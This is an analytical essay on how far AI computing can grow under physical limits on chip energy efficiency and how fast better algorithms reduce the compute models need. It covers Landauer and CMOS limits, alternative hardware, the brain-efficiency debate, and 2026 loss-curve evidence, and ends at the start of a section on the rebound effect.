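Applying the Landauer limit to AI chips requires knowing how many bits a chip erases per FLOP. Forethought reasons that an operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and outputs 8, so it erases at least 8. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, the limit is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Forethought estimates that today's chips achieve about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

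The figure of 10 is a fair minimum, but no conventional chip could get near it. Chips multiply using many small circuits called gates, most of which lose information. An AND gate, for instance, takes in two bits and outputs one. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) describe a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders, which needs about 300 transistors. They estimate that even a highly optimised chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors per 4-bit FLOP.

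The middle of that range, on a logarithmic scale, is 300. The amount of circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit FLOP would take about 1,200 switches. If each switch erases one bit, 1,000 erasures per FLOP is more realistic than 10. To get down to 10, a chip would have to do almost all its intermediate steps without erasing anything, which would essentially make it a reversible computer.

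Conventional chips also need more than the minimum energy per bit, because heat makes atoms and electrons jostle at random and can flip a bit by accident. The chance of an error is roughly:

**chance of error = e^(-E / kT)**

Here E is the energy barrier that holds the bit in place. If E is only kT ln 2, the chance is one half, and the bit is useless. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times more energy, and 30 is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

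| Step | Forethought | Conventional switching |
|---|---|---|
| Erasures per joule at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^20 |
| Erasures per FLOP | 10 | 1,000 |
| Extra energy for reliability | none | 30 times |
| Highest efficiency, in FLOP per joule | 3 × 10^19 | 10^16 |
| Room for improvement over 10^13 | 3 million times | 1,000 times |

With these two changes, the gap shrinks from 6.5 orders of magnitude to 3. Even the factor of 30 may be too low. At that energy, a transistor would make an error about once in a billion switches. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors, and if a tenth of them switch in each of its 1.83 billion cycles a second, the chip would make more than ten billion errors a second. Keeping errors below one a year would take about 90 times the Landauer limit, which would reduce the gap to about 2.5 orders of magnitude. The circuits that control a chip can't tolerate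 errors, although AI models can tolerate some in their arithmetic.

Forethought's column gives something close to a law limit, while the other gives a design limit, because it assumes that the chip turns all of a bit's energy into heat every time the bit switches. All ordinary chips do this, but physics doesn't require it.

### The limit for present transistors

Even the lower figure leaves out the wires. Ho and colleagues included them in their estimate for CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all processors. Charging and discharging a wire costs:

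**energy per wire = capacitance per metre × length × voltage²**

Capacitance is the charge a wire stores per volt. For the H100, Ho and colleagues give a capacitance of about 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre and an average wire length of roughly 240 nanometres per transistor. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging one such wire uses 2.4 × 10^-17 joules, about 8,000 times the Landauer limit.

Engineers can reduce the energy needed to charge a chip's wires by lowering their capacitance per metre, shortening them, or lowering the voltage. Capacitance per metre has hardly changed since 2007, and Ho and colleagues think it could fall tenfold at most. Wires get shorter as transistors shrink. Lowering the voltage helps most because the energy depends on the voltage squared, so going from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut the energy by a factor of 49. But transistors don't switch off cleanly at low voltage,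 and current leaks through them.

A new design can remove a limit that looked serious, as happened with leakage. In the early 2000s, engineers wrongly predicted that leakage would soon become the main use of power in processors. At the rate typical of older transistors, the H100's 80 billion transistors would leak about 520 watts, most of the chip's 700-watt rating. A newer shape of transistor, the FinFET, cut this to about a hundredth of a watt.

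Apart from leakage, the energy goes to transistors and wires. At the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, each uses about 5 × 10^-17 joules per 4-bit FLOP. Their simulation over the full ranges gives a most likely limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit FLOP per joule. They convert this to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit FLOP per joule, about 207 times the H100's efficiency.

That estimate is optimistic in one respect, because it covers mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic units, and fetching data from memory takes far more energy than the arithmetic. A chip could reach the limit for arithmetic and still waste most of its energy moving data.

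At 40% a year, a 200-fold improvement takes ln 200 ÷ ln 1.4, or about 16 years. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the limit around 2038. The table also covers the slower rate in EPRI's range and the uncertainty in the limit.

| Improvement left | Years at 26% a year | Years at 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 17 | 12 |
| 200 times | 23 | 16 |
| 1,000 times | 30 | 21 |

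Recent chips have improved more slowly than this when the precision stays the same. At 16 bits, the GB300 does about 1.8 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, only 26% more than the H100 did about three years earlier. At that pace of 8% a year, the remaining 160-fold improvement would take more than 60 years.

Progress in transistors alone is similar. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM's newest chip technology is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021, an improvement of at most 11% a year. IBM expects products that use the new technology within five years.

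Sustaining 40% a year therefore requires other sources of improvement. One is lower precision, which the 207-fold figure excludes because it compares chips at the same precision. Going from 16 to 4 bits would ideally cut energy use by a further factor of 16, but only once. Another is better circuit design. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a general-purpose processor, designed by the company's AI systems, with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern processor core on 25 test programs. That gain equals four and a half years of progress at 40%. But the company has taken the design only as far as the final layout for manufacture, and general-purpose processors have much more overhead than AI chips, so they have more waste to remove.

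For forecasts of the next decade, how fast chips improve matters more than the limit on their efficiency. If chips became 200 times as efficient, a one-gigawatt site could do about 8 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, four times as much as the training run that Epoch AI forecast for 2030. A forecaster who expects chip efficiency to stop improving before 2030 has to explain why it would stop so far below the limit.

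### Heat and packing density

A chip also has to get rid of its heat, which limits how closely engineers can pack transistors, even very efficient ones. The H100 releases 700 watts from about 8 square centimetres of silicon, or 86 watts per square centimetre. The GB300 has twice the silicon and twice the power, so its figure is about the same.

A reader's comment on the blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) cites a 2003 calculation by Zhirnov and colleagues for switches packed as tightly as physics permits. Even if each switch used only the minimum energy, together they would release 5 to 10 million watts per square centimetre, compared with about 6,000 at the surface of the Sun. At 5 million watts per square centimetre, cooling a chip the size of the H100 with water that warms by 10°C would take about a tonne of water every second.

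This doesn't limit the efficiency of a computer, because an engineer can always spread the switches out or run them more slowly. But spreading them out requires longer wires, which use more energy, and running them more slowly means buying more chips for the same work.

Stacking circuits in layers makes cooling harder, since the heat from every layer has to leave through the same surface. IBM's new technology stacks transistors vertically and nearly doubles their density. If each transistor uses about 59% as much energy as before and runs at the same speed, the heat per square centimetre still rises by about 18%. Memory is more sensitive to heat. Constantin explains in *The Transistor Cliff* that warm memory loses its data sooner, so the chip has to refresh it more often, which produces more heat. In 2023 she thought stacks of more than 12 layers might be infeasible for this reason.

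*The Kelvin Limit* discusses a calculation by Nachtrieb and Smith that if energy demand grew by 15% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to boiling point in 67 years. That requires demand to grow about 22,000-fold. The Earth would become uninhabitable long before then, but the supply of chips and power plants would still have to grow enormously before this limit mattered.

### Hardware that could pass the transistor limit

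Ho and colleagues say their estimate excludes reversible circuits, analogue circuits, computing with light or electron spin, processors that compute inside their memory, and engineered nanomaterials. Engineers are working on several of these, but most measurements so far are of a single component or a small test chip.

**Reversible computing** could in theory cut energy use the most because it avoids the Landauer limit. A reversible chip keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it doesn't have to erase its intermediate results. It also raises and lowers voltages gradually, which lets it recover much of the energy it put into its wires. FirstPrinciples, a physics site, reports theoretical estimates that such chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones.

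The London start-up Vaire has built a test chip called Ice River. Kahn (2025) reported the company's early finding that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations. According to eeNews Europe, that figure comes from the resonator, the part that supplies and recovers the energy. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told the outlet that the chip's logic was "intentionally kept relatively simple and unoptimized".

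Ice River saves less energy when it does arithmetic than when it only stores charge. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation in an August 2025 test. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for a set of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. If the factor is the ordinary circuit's energy use divided by Ice River's, the adder saved 29%, which matches Science News' figure, and the capacitors, which only store charge, saved 44%.

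A factor of 1.41 equals about one year of progress at 40% a year. Ice River also uses a 22-nanometre manufacturing process that is more than a decade old, so beating a regular chip made the same way doesn't mean beating a GB300. Ice River matters because it achieved a net recovery of energy with the power supply on the same chip. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert said that statistical physicists regarded logically reversible computing as a "non-starter". Ice River shows that a real circuit can save some energy, but it is far from settling whether large savings are practical.

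The main difficulty is speed. When a reversible chip takes twice as long for each step, it loses about half as much energy per step, so its power falls to a quarter. Doing the same amount of computing then takes twice as many chips and half the power. For the one-gigawatt site with yearly costs of $4.0 billion for chips and $0.9 billion for electricity, that would save $450 million a year on electricity but add $4 billion a year for chips. Running chips slower makes sense only if they become much cheaper or power becomes almost impossible to get. Vaire aims to have a commercially competitive chip in 2027 or 2028. FirstPrinciples mentions phones as a possible market alongside AI, since a phone's battery puts a tighter limit on power.

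**Analogue in-memory computing** is designed to reduce the energy used to move data. The chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. When the chip applies a voltage, the current through the device equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. The chip can therefore multiply and add without fetching the weights.

Higher precision takes much more energy on an analogue chip, because a current of N electrons fluctuates by about the square root of N. Telling apart the 256 levels of an 8-bit number therefore takes about 65,000 electrons, while 256 electrons are enough for the 16 levels of a 4-bit number. Each extra bit quadruples the energy, so analogue chips are attractive only for low-precision work. The trend towards 4-bit models helps them, but they also use energy to convert signals to and from digital form. Constantin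 notes that laboratories have made memristors, one candidate for the storage device, as small as about 1 nanometre, but the size of one component is weak evidence of how much energy a whole processor would use.

**Optical computing** replaces electric currents with light. Constantin describes experimental optical switches that work 1,000 to a million times as fast as transistors. But the channels that carry light can't be much narrower than its wavelength, which is hundreds of nanometres, while transistors have features of tens of nanometres, so a chip can hold far fewer optical switches than transistors. Light is more promising for carrying data between chips, where the distances are long and electrical links use 1 to 10 picojoules per bit.

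**Thermodynamic computing** uses the random fluctuations that other chips have to suppress. Some AI methods need many random numbers, and a noisy circuit can supply them without the arithmetic that a digital chip would do. ARIA, a British government agency that funds early research, presents one such chip, Normal Computing's CN101, in *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026). Building CN101 proves that a factory can make such a chip, but its value for AI depends on how much of a model's work engineers can recast as random sampling.

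### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Jacob Cannell concludes in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit on energy efficiency, given its size. If so, he argues, chips that match the brain will have little room left to improve. He was answering Yudkowsky, who put the gap at a factor of about a million and saw it as one reason why AI could improve very fast after reaching human level.

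Most of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as the minimum energy an operation needs. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, it uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation. How far that figure is from the limit depends on which minimum one accepts.

| Assumed minimum for one operation | Energy in joules | Brain uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10^-20 | 700,000 times as much |
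| 1,000 erasures at 30 times the limit | 9 × 10^-17 | 200 times as much |
| Cannell's minimum for an analogue 8-bit multiplication | 10^-15 | 20 times as much |

The first row is close to Yudkowsky's figure, and the last is close to Cannell's, though Cannell assumes 10 watts instead of 20. So both figures can be right about the same brain.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, objects to three of Cannell's assumptions. The first is that a reliable bit takes about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), some 50 times the Landauer limit. The reply points out that a computer needs this energy to hold the bit but can recover most of it afterwards. The second is that a computer must multiply with noisy analogue signals, as the brain does. The reply argues that physics doesn't require this, and that a digital multiplication could in principle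 use less than 0.32 electronvolts. The third is that a bit uses energy for every nanometre of wire it travels. Moving a bit takes no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

Cannell answers that every conventional computer loses this energy, and so does the brain. He accepts that reversible machines could do better but doubts that anyone will make them practical soon. The two sides disagree about whether analysts may assume, when calculating a limit, that a computer loses the energy that holds its bits and charges its wires. When a commenter pressed him, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation".

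The experiment by Barros and colleagues supports his critics on the physics. The barrier that held the bit in their lever was 12.5 kT high, 18 times the Landauer limit, yet slow erasure dissipated only 0.69 kT, so the barrier's energy did not have to be lost. But the erasure took a fifth of a second, and a practical computer would have to erase bits billions of times faster.

Cannell's claim is therefore about a design limit, and even then it is doubtful. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit, noting that some biological systems use chemical gradients of billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. Wolpert leaned the other way, because the brain uses so much energy that evolution has presumably put it under strong pressure to save some. But evolution can only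 improve on the parts it has, and a cell that signals with ions has to spend energy pumping them back out.

Ho and colleagues' estimate of the limit for transistors, converted to 8-bit numbers, is about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, it does 5 × 10^13 operations per joule. That would make it 14 times as efficient as a GB300 at its rated speed, but chips of the present type could eventually be 24 times as efficient as the brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary by orders of magnitude, so this 24-fold advantage could be far larger or disappear.

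One commenter objected that AI developers can make more GPUs, however efficient each one is. Cannell replied that NVIDIA was not yet producing a million high-end GPUs a year and that even a tenfold increase would take time. Annual output had reached a million by 2024.

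## How fast better algorithms reduce the computation AI needs

A company that can't get more power or better chips can still look for algorithms that need fewer operations. This seems the easiest way around a physical shortage, because new software requires no construction. Whether it works depends on how fast algorithms improve and how much of their past improvement came from growth in compute.

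### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much compute developers need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. They rebuilt newer programs and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the best program of 2012, which means the compute needed had halved about every 16 months.

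For language models, researchers usually hold constant how well a model predicts text, measured by its loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text, and average the results. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39 and 50% gives 0.69, so a lower loss means better prediction.

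Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used this measure for what became the standard estimate. (Anson Ho also led the estimate of the energy limit for transistors.) They collected the test results of 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and started from a known relationship:

**loss = E + A / (model size)^α + B / (amount of data)^β**

E is the loss that no model can avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from the results. Ho and his colleagues then let each weight and each piece of training text count for more every year, as if better methods had made the model larger and the data more plentiful. They estimated the two yearly rates, one for model size and one for data, that best matched the results. They left out E, which their data couldn't determine and which made little difference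 to the rates. Training compute is roughly 6 × model size × amount of data, so the two rates together determine how fast the need for compute fell.

The computation AI needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year. Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000 times. Over the same period, the computation developers used grew about a million times, so most of the progress came from using more computation.

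Ho and colleagues had doubts about the 22,000-fold estimate. Their data did not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain, and they could not separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text. They also warned that some innovations might help large models much more than small ones.

### Newer estimates

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey from February 2026, found that pre-training was becoming several times more efficient each year. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, before developers train it to follow instructions or solve problems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay, compares the eight-month figure with two estimates that nearly match it. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The other is based on how fast the price of running open models has fallen, excluding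 the part due to cheaper hardware.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published model design and one public text collection from each of several years between 2019 and 2025. (Patel is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, not the founder of SemiAnalysis.) They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. For models trained with 10^19 FLOP, better text was worth as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a combined gain of about 44-fold over six years.

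MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate. For each score on an index of tests, it looks at the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model.

| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Gain per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Prediction of text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) | 8 months (5 to 14) |
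| Patel and Han | Scores of small models on easy tests, 2019–2025 | 1.9 times | 13 months |
| Prices of open models | Test scores, when running the model | 3 times | 7½ months |
| Amodei's guess in 2025 | Not specified | 4 times | 6 months |
| MIRI | Score on an index of tests | 60 times | 2 months |

Four of the five estimates fall between about 2 and 4 times a year. The 60-fold estimate probably differs because it covers everything that raises a test score, including training after the pre-training stage. It also describes how little compute a company needs to catch up with the leader. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on text from a stronger model, so it doesn't have to repeat all the computation the leader did. The leader has nobody to copy, so it gains little from these savings.

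Prices are an even worse measure of progress in algorithms. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, but part of that fall can come from cheaper chips or lower profit margins rather than better algorithms.

At 2.8 times a year, developers would need about 29 years to use up the 13 orders of magnitude that Forethought allowed for software.

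### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained a small modern transformer, removed its improvements, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most single improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward. All the improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM, reduced compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7, so some of them must overlap.

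Including published estimates for three improvements they didn't test (mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens) brings the total to about 76-fold. The estimate by Ho's team is nearly 300 times as large.

Most of the missing gain turned up when Gundlach and colleagues trained models of different sizes. To reach a loss of 3.4, after subtracting the unavoidable part, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. To reach 2.5 it needed 29 times less. The advantage grows because the two designs improve at different rates. If the LSTM's avoidable loss falls in proportion to compute^-a and the transformer's to compute^-b, then:

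**transformer's advantage ∝ compute^(1 − a/b)**

Since b is larger than a, the exponent is positive. By the paper's figures, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold, which implies an exponent of about 0.35. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies that advantage by about 2.2, even without new algorithms.

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the scale the paper uses for 2023, switching from LSTMs to an early form of the transformer cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between model size and data, which DeepMind researchers worked out in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, cuts it by another factor of 3.7. Both gains are larger at larger scale. All other improvements contribute a factor of 2.6. Together, these gains cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 a year, and the first two account for 88% of the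 total on a logarithmic scale.

So the measured rate of progress depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. Efficiency grows 63% a year when each year's largest mixture-of-experts transformer is compared with an LSTM, but it doesn't grow at all when the comparison is with an ordinary transformer, because that advantage stays at a factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the mistake as confusing the growing benefit of one old improvement with a stream of new ones.

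The figure of 352 is an extrapolation from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million weights, and a modest error in the measured exponents would change it a lot. Large LSTMs might also do better than the paper assumes, because few people have studied how to tune them. The study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training. But the experiments directly measured the gap widening with scale, which fits the warning that Ho and his colleagues gave about their own result.

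Patel and Han similarly think the main contribution of model design was to make large amounts of compute usable at all, since big runs tend to become unstable or run out of memory. They also suspect that carefully chosen text matters less for large models, which have room for text of mixed quality. Their 12-fold gain from data would then shrink with scale while the gain from the transformer grows, and a single yearly rate doesn't show either change.

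Gundlach and his colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms improved perhaps 20-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 1.3 times a year, which is slower than chips improved. A leading company that couldn't get more power would be better off than this estimate suggests, because its training runs are far larger. If it were limited to 10^27 FLOP, it would keep the full benefit of the transformer at that size and lose only the extra benefit that further growth would have brought. It would also have more trouble finding new methods, because an invention that helps only in larger runs would look useless in the runs it could do.

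In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that the loss would be small, because he thinks AI companies compare each new model with last year's methods rather than with an LSTM. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Last year's methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of 3.3 times. To remove the effect of scale, it could train a model with the new methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5 times.

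In this example, most of the gain remains. But Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and only they have the figures to check his guess. He asks them to publish those figures.

A rough calculation suggests that better algorithms would only partly offset a shortage of compute. If a shortage cut the growth of training compute from 4.2-fold a year to 2.1-fold, the rate that the sites planned for 2028 and a 40% yearly gain in chip efficiency would allow, and algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 6-fold a year instead of 12-fold. To make up the whole difference, algorithms would have to improve 5.6-fold a year, just above the top of the range that Ho and his colleagues gave. Scale dependence makes this harder, since slower growth in compute also slows the gains from methods already in use.

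### The fall in OpenAI's training loss in 2026

Few of these estimates include models from the past year, because the leading companies had stopped publishing the necessary numbers. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released some of them for the company's own models (Pachocki, 2026). *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where they appeared, also proposed that AI companies use loss as a shared measure of progress when they set safety standards.

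OpenAI tested 13 base models, which have been through pre-training only, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022. It used a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. In METR's analysis of the results, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

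Because loss is a logarithm, these numbers can be converted into probabilities. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose about 2% a year in the early period and about 17% a year in the later one.

Steady growth in compute would not produce this pattern. Depending on the study, the avoidable part of the loss is proportional to compute raised to a power between −0.09 and −0.15, so ten times the compute removes 19 to 30% of the remaining avoidable loss. Each further tenfold increase removes a smaller amount. For loss to fall faster, either compute must have started growing much more quickly or algorithms must have started improving much more quickly.

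Pachocki's chart plots loss against date, so it doesn't show whether newer models improved because they used more training compute or because they used it more efficiently. Raschka would love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would show whether the newer models lie further along the old curve or on a lower one, with less loss for the same compute.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post by a pseudonymous forum user, offers an explanation that needs no sudden burst of invention. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together. It then had far more computing capacity than its earlier runs had used, and trained several larger models in quick succession. The writer doesn't insist that this is what happened,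 only that it is the ordinary explanation that others have to beat.

The record before 2026 supports this. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A sevenfold acceleration therefore comes partly from comparing against an unusually slow period. On METR's fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026. If two years of unreleased research went into that fall, it makes sense to average over the period since February 2024, which gives about 0.06 a year. That is still an acceleration, but less than threefold.

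According to gw, algorithms and compute both contributed, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed. GPT-6 Astra's larger training run must explain some of the fall. So the result is good evidence that pre-training had not plateaued, but weak evidence that algorithms now improve seven times as fast as before.

There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Larger tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress in the early years and made the later fall look steeper. It couldn't have caused the later fall unless OpenAI changed the method again. OpenAI also concedes that the sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Code is also only one kind of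 text, and a model trained on more code will predict code better even without a better algorithm.

Anthropic's chief science officer answered with his own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss is falling at Anthropic as well, but he warns that the curve leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. The omission is large, because two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) finds that among open models, capability at a constant loss rises about half as fast (35 to 75%) as it does at the frontier.

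An estimate based on loss alone therefore misses perhaps half of the improvement in what models can do. Physical limits still apply to that half, since reinforcement learning and long reasoning also use a great deal of compute. Ho and a colleague estimated in 2025 that switching to reasoning models helped as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but these models cost much more to run.

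Pachocki expects AI to help discover better training algorithms, perhaps as early as 2027. If it does, the rates of improvement from 2012 to 2023 will be of little use for predicting later progress.

### Three methods that save computation

Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic by leaving most of the network unused for each token. The designer replaces a large block of the network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. The model can then store a lot of knowledge without using all of it every time. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from published comparisons that this reduces computation about twofold.

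That is far less than the 25- to 50-fold saving that Andrew Trask credited to DeepSeek's models, because Trask compared the number of weights a model uses for one token with the total number it has. An ordinary model of the same total size would be better than the mixture, so a fair comparison would use a smaller ordinary model that performs as well as the mixture. The chips also have to hold every expert in memory, including those a given token doesn't use.

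Low-precision arithmetic, such as using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, reduces the energy and data movement each FLOP requires but not the number of FLOP. It therefore belongs under hardware efficiency in the equation for effective compute, and a forecaster who also counts it as an algorithmic gain counts it twice. It still requires better algorithms, because training with less precise numbers can go wrong in ways that researchers have to learn to prevent.

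The gains from lower precision tend to be smaller in practice than the chips' rated speeds suggest. In the LMSYS tests, lower precision accounted for a speed-up of 1.4 to 1.5 times. In training, lost accuracy can offset part of the gain. NVIDIA found that a model trained in a rival 4-bit format needed 36% more text to reach the same quality as one trained in NVIDIA's own format. If a new format doubled a chip's speed but carried that same penalty, the net gain would be just under 1.5 times.

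An optimiser is the rule for changing a model's weights after each batch of training text. Most developers have used versions of Adam, which adjusts every weight separately based on its recent history. Muon, which came out in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as one matrix. A few strong patterns often dominate the changes computed from the training text, and Muon evens them out so that the layer also learns from the weaker ones. Muon needs some extra arithmetic at each step but fewer steps overall.

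Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, reported in 2025 that the Muon optimiser needed about 52% of the training FLOP that Adam did. Later that year, a Stanford group led by Kaiyue Wen tuned each optimiser with equal care and found a smaller gain. In their tests, Muon and similar methods were 1.4 times as fast as Adam for models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If that trend continues, Muon will be worth little in the largest runs, unlike the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. The disagreement also shows how easily a new method can look good when it is compared with a poorly tuned rival.

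Multiplying the higher figures for all three gives about 5.6 times. At 4.2-fold a year, compute grows that much in 14 months. The 5.6 is probably too high, because improvements overlap, as the 7.9 and 21.7 in the experiments by Gundlach's group showed. A developer can also make each of these changes only once, and the leading companies have presumably made most of them, so further progress at the same rate requires a steady supply of new ideas.

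### Matrix multiplication in theory and on a chip

Language models spend most of their arithmetic multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A faster way to multiply them would help every model without retraining. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of how far the amount of arithmetic needed for this can fall in principle.

The ordinary method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81. By 2024 researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.371, and many expected the minimum to be 2, since any method has to write out n² answers. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes two OpenAI papers that put the minimum at 9/4, or 2.25. The first, from October, shows that methods can reach this exponent, and several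 mathematicians have since reproduced the result in their own ways. The second, from 24 November, gives the proof that no method can have a lower exponent. OpenAI also wrote the result for the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The exponent describes only how the work grows as the tables get larger. The total number of multiplications is the power of n times a constant, and methods with very low exponents tend to have enormous constants. For n = 10,000, a realistic size for a large language model, n³ is 10^12 and n^2.25 is 10^9, so the new method would need a thousandth as many multiplications if both constants were 1. If its constant were a million, it would need more multiplications than the ordinary method until n reached 100 million. A single table of that size holds 10^16 numbers, or 10,000 terabytes at one byte each.

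Chips also limit the gains from faster matrix multiplication. Strassen's method replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven, so it saves at most 12.5% each time a program applies it, and it needs many more additions. Modern GPUs have circuits built for the ordinary method that multiply and add in a single operation. The extra additions would run on slower parts of the chip, and the program would have to store and fetch more intermediate results. Rounding errors also build up faster, which is a serious drawback with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. Maier concludes that the 9/4 result would not change practical computing.

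The November paper also gives a minimum for multiplying two n-by-n tables of any size, which is n^2.25 ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. The Lean version covers the exponent but not this exact minimum. For n = 10,000 the minimum is about 500 million, so by the paper's figure an exact general method needs at least a two-thousandth as many multiplications as the ordinary one. No new kind of chip can get past a mathematical limit like this. But the limit applies only to methods that multiply any two tables exactly, and an AI developer can accept approximate answers or skip part of the multiplication, as mixture-of-experts models do.

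The faster routines that AI systems have designed for real chips bring much smaller gains. In 2022 Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor found ways to multiply large matrices 10 to 20% faster than the usual methods on particular chips. In 2025 the company's coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up an important matrix routine in Gemini's training by 23%, without lowering the exponent, by finding a better way to divide the work into pieces that suit the chip. Because the routine was only part of the training, total training time fell by 1%. Compute growing 4.2-fold a year increases by about that much in two and a half days.

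## Whether efficiency gains reduce the energy that computing uses

Better algorithms and chips reduce the energy each task takes. Whether they also reduce computing's total energy use depends on how much more computing people do once it is cheaper. Economists call this extra use the rebound effect. If it is large enough to raise total energy use, they call the result the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

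### How the rebound effect works

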